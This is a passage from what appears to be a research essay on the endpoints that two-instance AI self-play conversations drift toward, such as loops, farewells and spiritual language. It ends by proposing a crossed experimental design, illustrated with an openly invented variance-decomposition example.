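| Free choice of topic | Designs systems and keeps revising them | Ordinary conversation at first, then a decision system by turn 22 |
| Climbing | Advice about climbing grades, then one line repeated word for word | Stays on climbing, in technical detail |

With a free choice of topic, the prohibitions delayed the usual behavior. The conversation began with the topic of feeling busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, the instances were asking for two keywords that would select a ten-minute task, and at the end they were exchanging rules for writing a rough first sentence. This could be a weaker pull toward the same endpoint, or the prompt might have moved the endpoint from engineering documents to self-help procedures. Distinguishing these explanations would take a longer conversation and a measure that doesn't count every set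 of instructions as a system.

The topic alone didn't prevent a loop. The instances moved from styles of climbing to why gyms grade routes differently, then to short scripts for explaining this to other people. They ended up sending each other the same line about grades being local. Only the combination of topic and prohibitions kept the conversation on climbing without an exact loop, and three runs of it gave roughly similar results.

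The researcher still saw GPT-5.2's usual style in how these last conversations analysed chains of causes, such as a foot slipping and suddenly putting more load on a hand. But climbers also talk about technique this way, and the researcher already knew which model had written the text. A stronger test would ask people to pick out GPT-5.2's conversations from a set of climbing conversations by several models. The other three combinations also need more runs before anyone can conclude that the two prompts work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

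Giving one instance the role of a human user changed what the instances talked about more than how they talked. Two instances of Grok started with a spreadsheet problem and within several turns were exchanging capitalized announcements about fantasy football, a video game and beer. Two instances of Claude kept saying goodbye and sending each other hearts, until one described its laptop closing. The researcher had expected a user role to bring the model back to normal conversation, but it didn't in either example. The compression ratio for Grok was 10 with the user role and 12 or 15 without it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 10 with the role and 12 without. These differences are no larger than those between repeated runs of some models.

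A persona can make more difference than an instruction. One reader ran about 30 open-ended self-play conversations, and most ended in bullet points about a technology. Another reader found that GPT-4o alone produced much the same kind of text. When its partner had an established mystical persona, however, GPT-4o adopted the partner's symbols and its language of stillness and sanctuary, even though GPT-4o had no persona of its own and could not see the partner's instructions. This second reader found such personas hard to produce in a test but reported that, once present, they reliably led to this endpoint. This would be consistent with two basins, with ordinary openings in one and the persona in the other.

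Prompts can also determine the shape of a path, as Tacheny's paraphrase and negation instructions did. In the paraphrase loops of Wang and colleagues, however, the two-step cycle persisted when the prompts varied and when different models took turns. Strict alternation between two models could itself produce such a cycle. If one prefers "fair pay" and the other "fair compensation", texts two steps apart will share a phrase because the same model wrote both. Two alternating prompts could have the same effect. Choosing the model or prompt at random in each round removes the regular alternation, so a cycle that survived random switching would be much stronger evidence than one seen under strict alternation.

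### A crossed design

Of the comparisons above, the four GPT-5.2 setups come closest to changing one thing at a time. The Claude comparison changes everything that differs between two releases, including size, data and fine-tuning. Later OLMo checkpoints differ in both the kind and the total amount of training. The user role changes the opening message, the instructions and the balance between the speakers. In the conversations with GPT-4o, both the partner and the subject changed with the persona.

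A crossed design runs every combination of the variables, with several seeds for each. Suppose two models each receive two prompts at two temperatures, with ten seeds per combination, for 80 conversations. The endpoint measure is the number of spiritual words per 100 words in the last five messages. The table uses invented numbers to show the average for each combination, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

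| Model | Prompt | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Talk freely | 9.6 (1) | 9.4 (2) |
| A | Talk about climbing | 4.6 (1) | 4.4 (2) |
| B | Talk freely | 3.6 (1) | 3.4 (2) |
| B | Talk about climbing | 2.6 (1) | 2.4 (2) |

To isolate the effect of one variable, the researcher averages over all the others. Model A averages 7 and model B averages 3. Each is 2 away from the overall average of 5, so the choice of model contributes a variance of 2², or 4. The prompts average 6.5 and 3.5, which gives 1.5², or 2.25. The temperatures average 5.1 and 4.9, which gives 0.1², or 0.01.

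The prompt also changes the average more for model A (by 5) than for model B (by 1). If its effect were the same for both, it would change each average by 3. Every cell is therefore 1 away from what the separate effects of model and prompt would predict, so this interaction contributes a variance of 1. The seeds contribute a variance of 2.5, the average of 1² and 2².

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
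|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.00 | 41% |
| Prompt | 2.25 | 23% |
| Model and prompt together | 1.00 | 10% |
| Temperature | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Seed | 2.50 | 26% |

Temperature accounts for almost none of the variation in average endpoints, but it doubles the spread among seeds, which is not visible in the table of shares. With ten seeds per combination, the difference of 0.2 in average endpoint between the temperatures would be smaller than its standard error of 0.35, but the difference in spread would be easy to detect. With only one seed per combination, as in most of the forum experiments, the spread could not be measured directly.

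The shares also depend on which prompts the researcher includes. If the climbing prompt were replaced by a second invitation to talk freely, with the same results as the first, the prompt's share would fall to zero and the model's would rise to 78 percent, even though the models were the same. A finding that endpoints depend mostly on the model should therefore come with a description of the prompts, and five phrasings of one invitation provide little variety.

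Measuring the conversations at turns 30 and 60 would show whether any of these effects are only differences in speed. If the gap between the models shrinks by turn 60, one of them may just be slower. When endings fall into separate types, such as bliss, farewells and repeated text, the same design can compare the share of each type instead of an average. It can also include other variables, such as the partner, the number of speakers or the length of the memory, but each new variable with two settings doubles the number of conversations.
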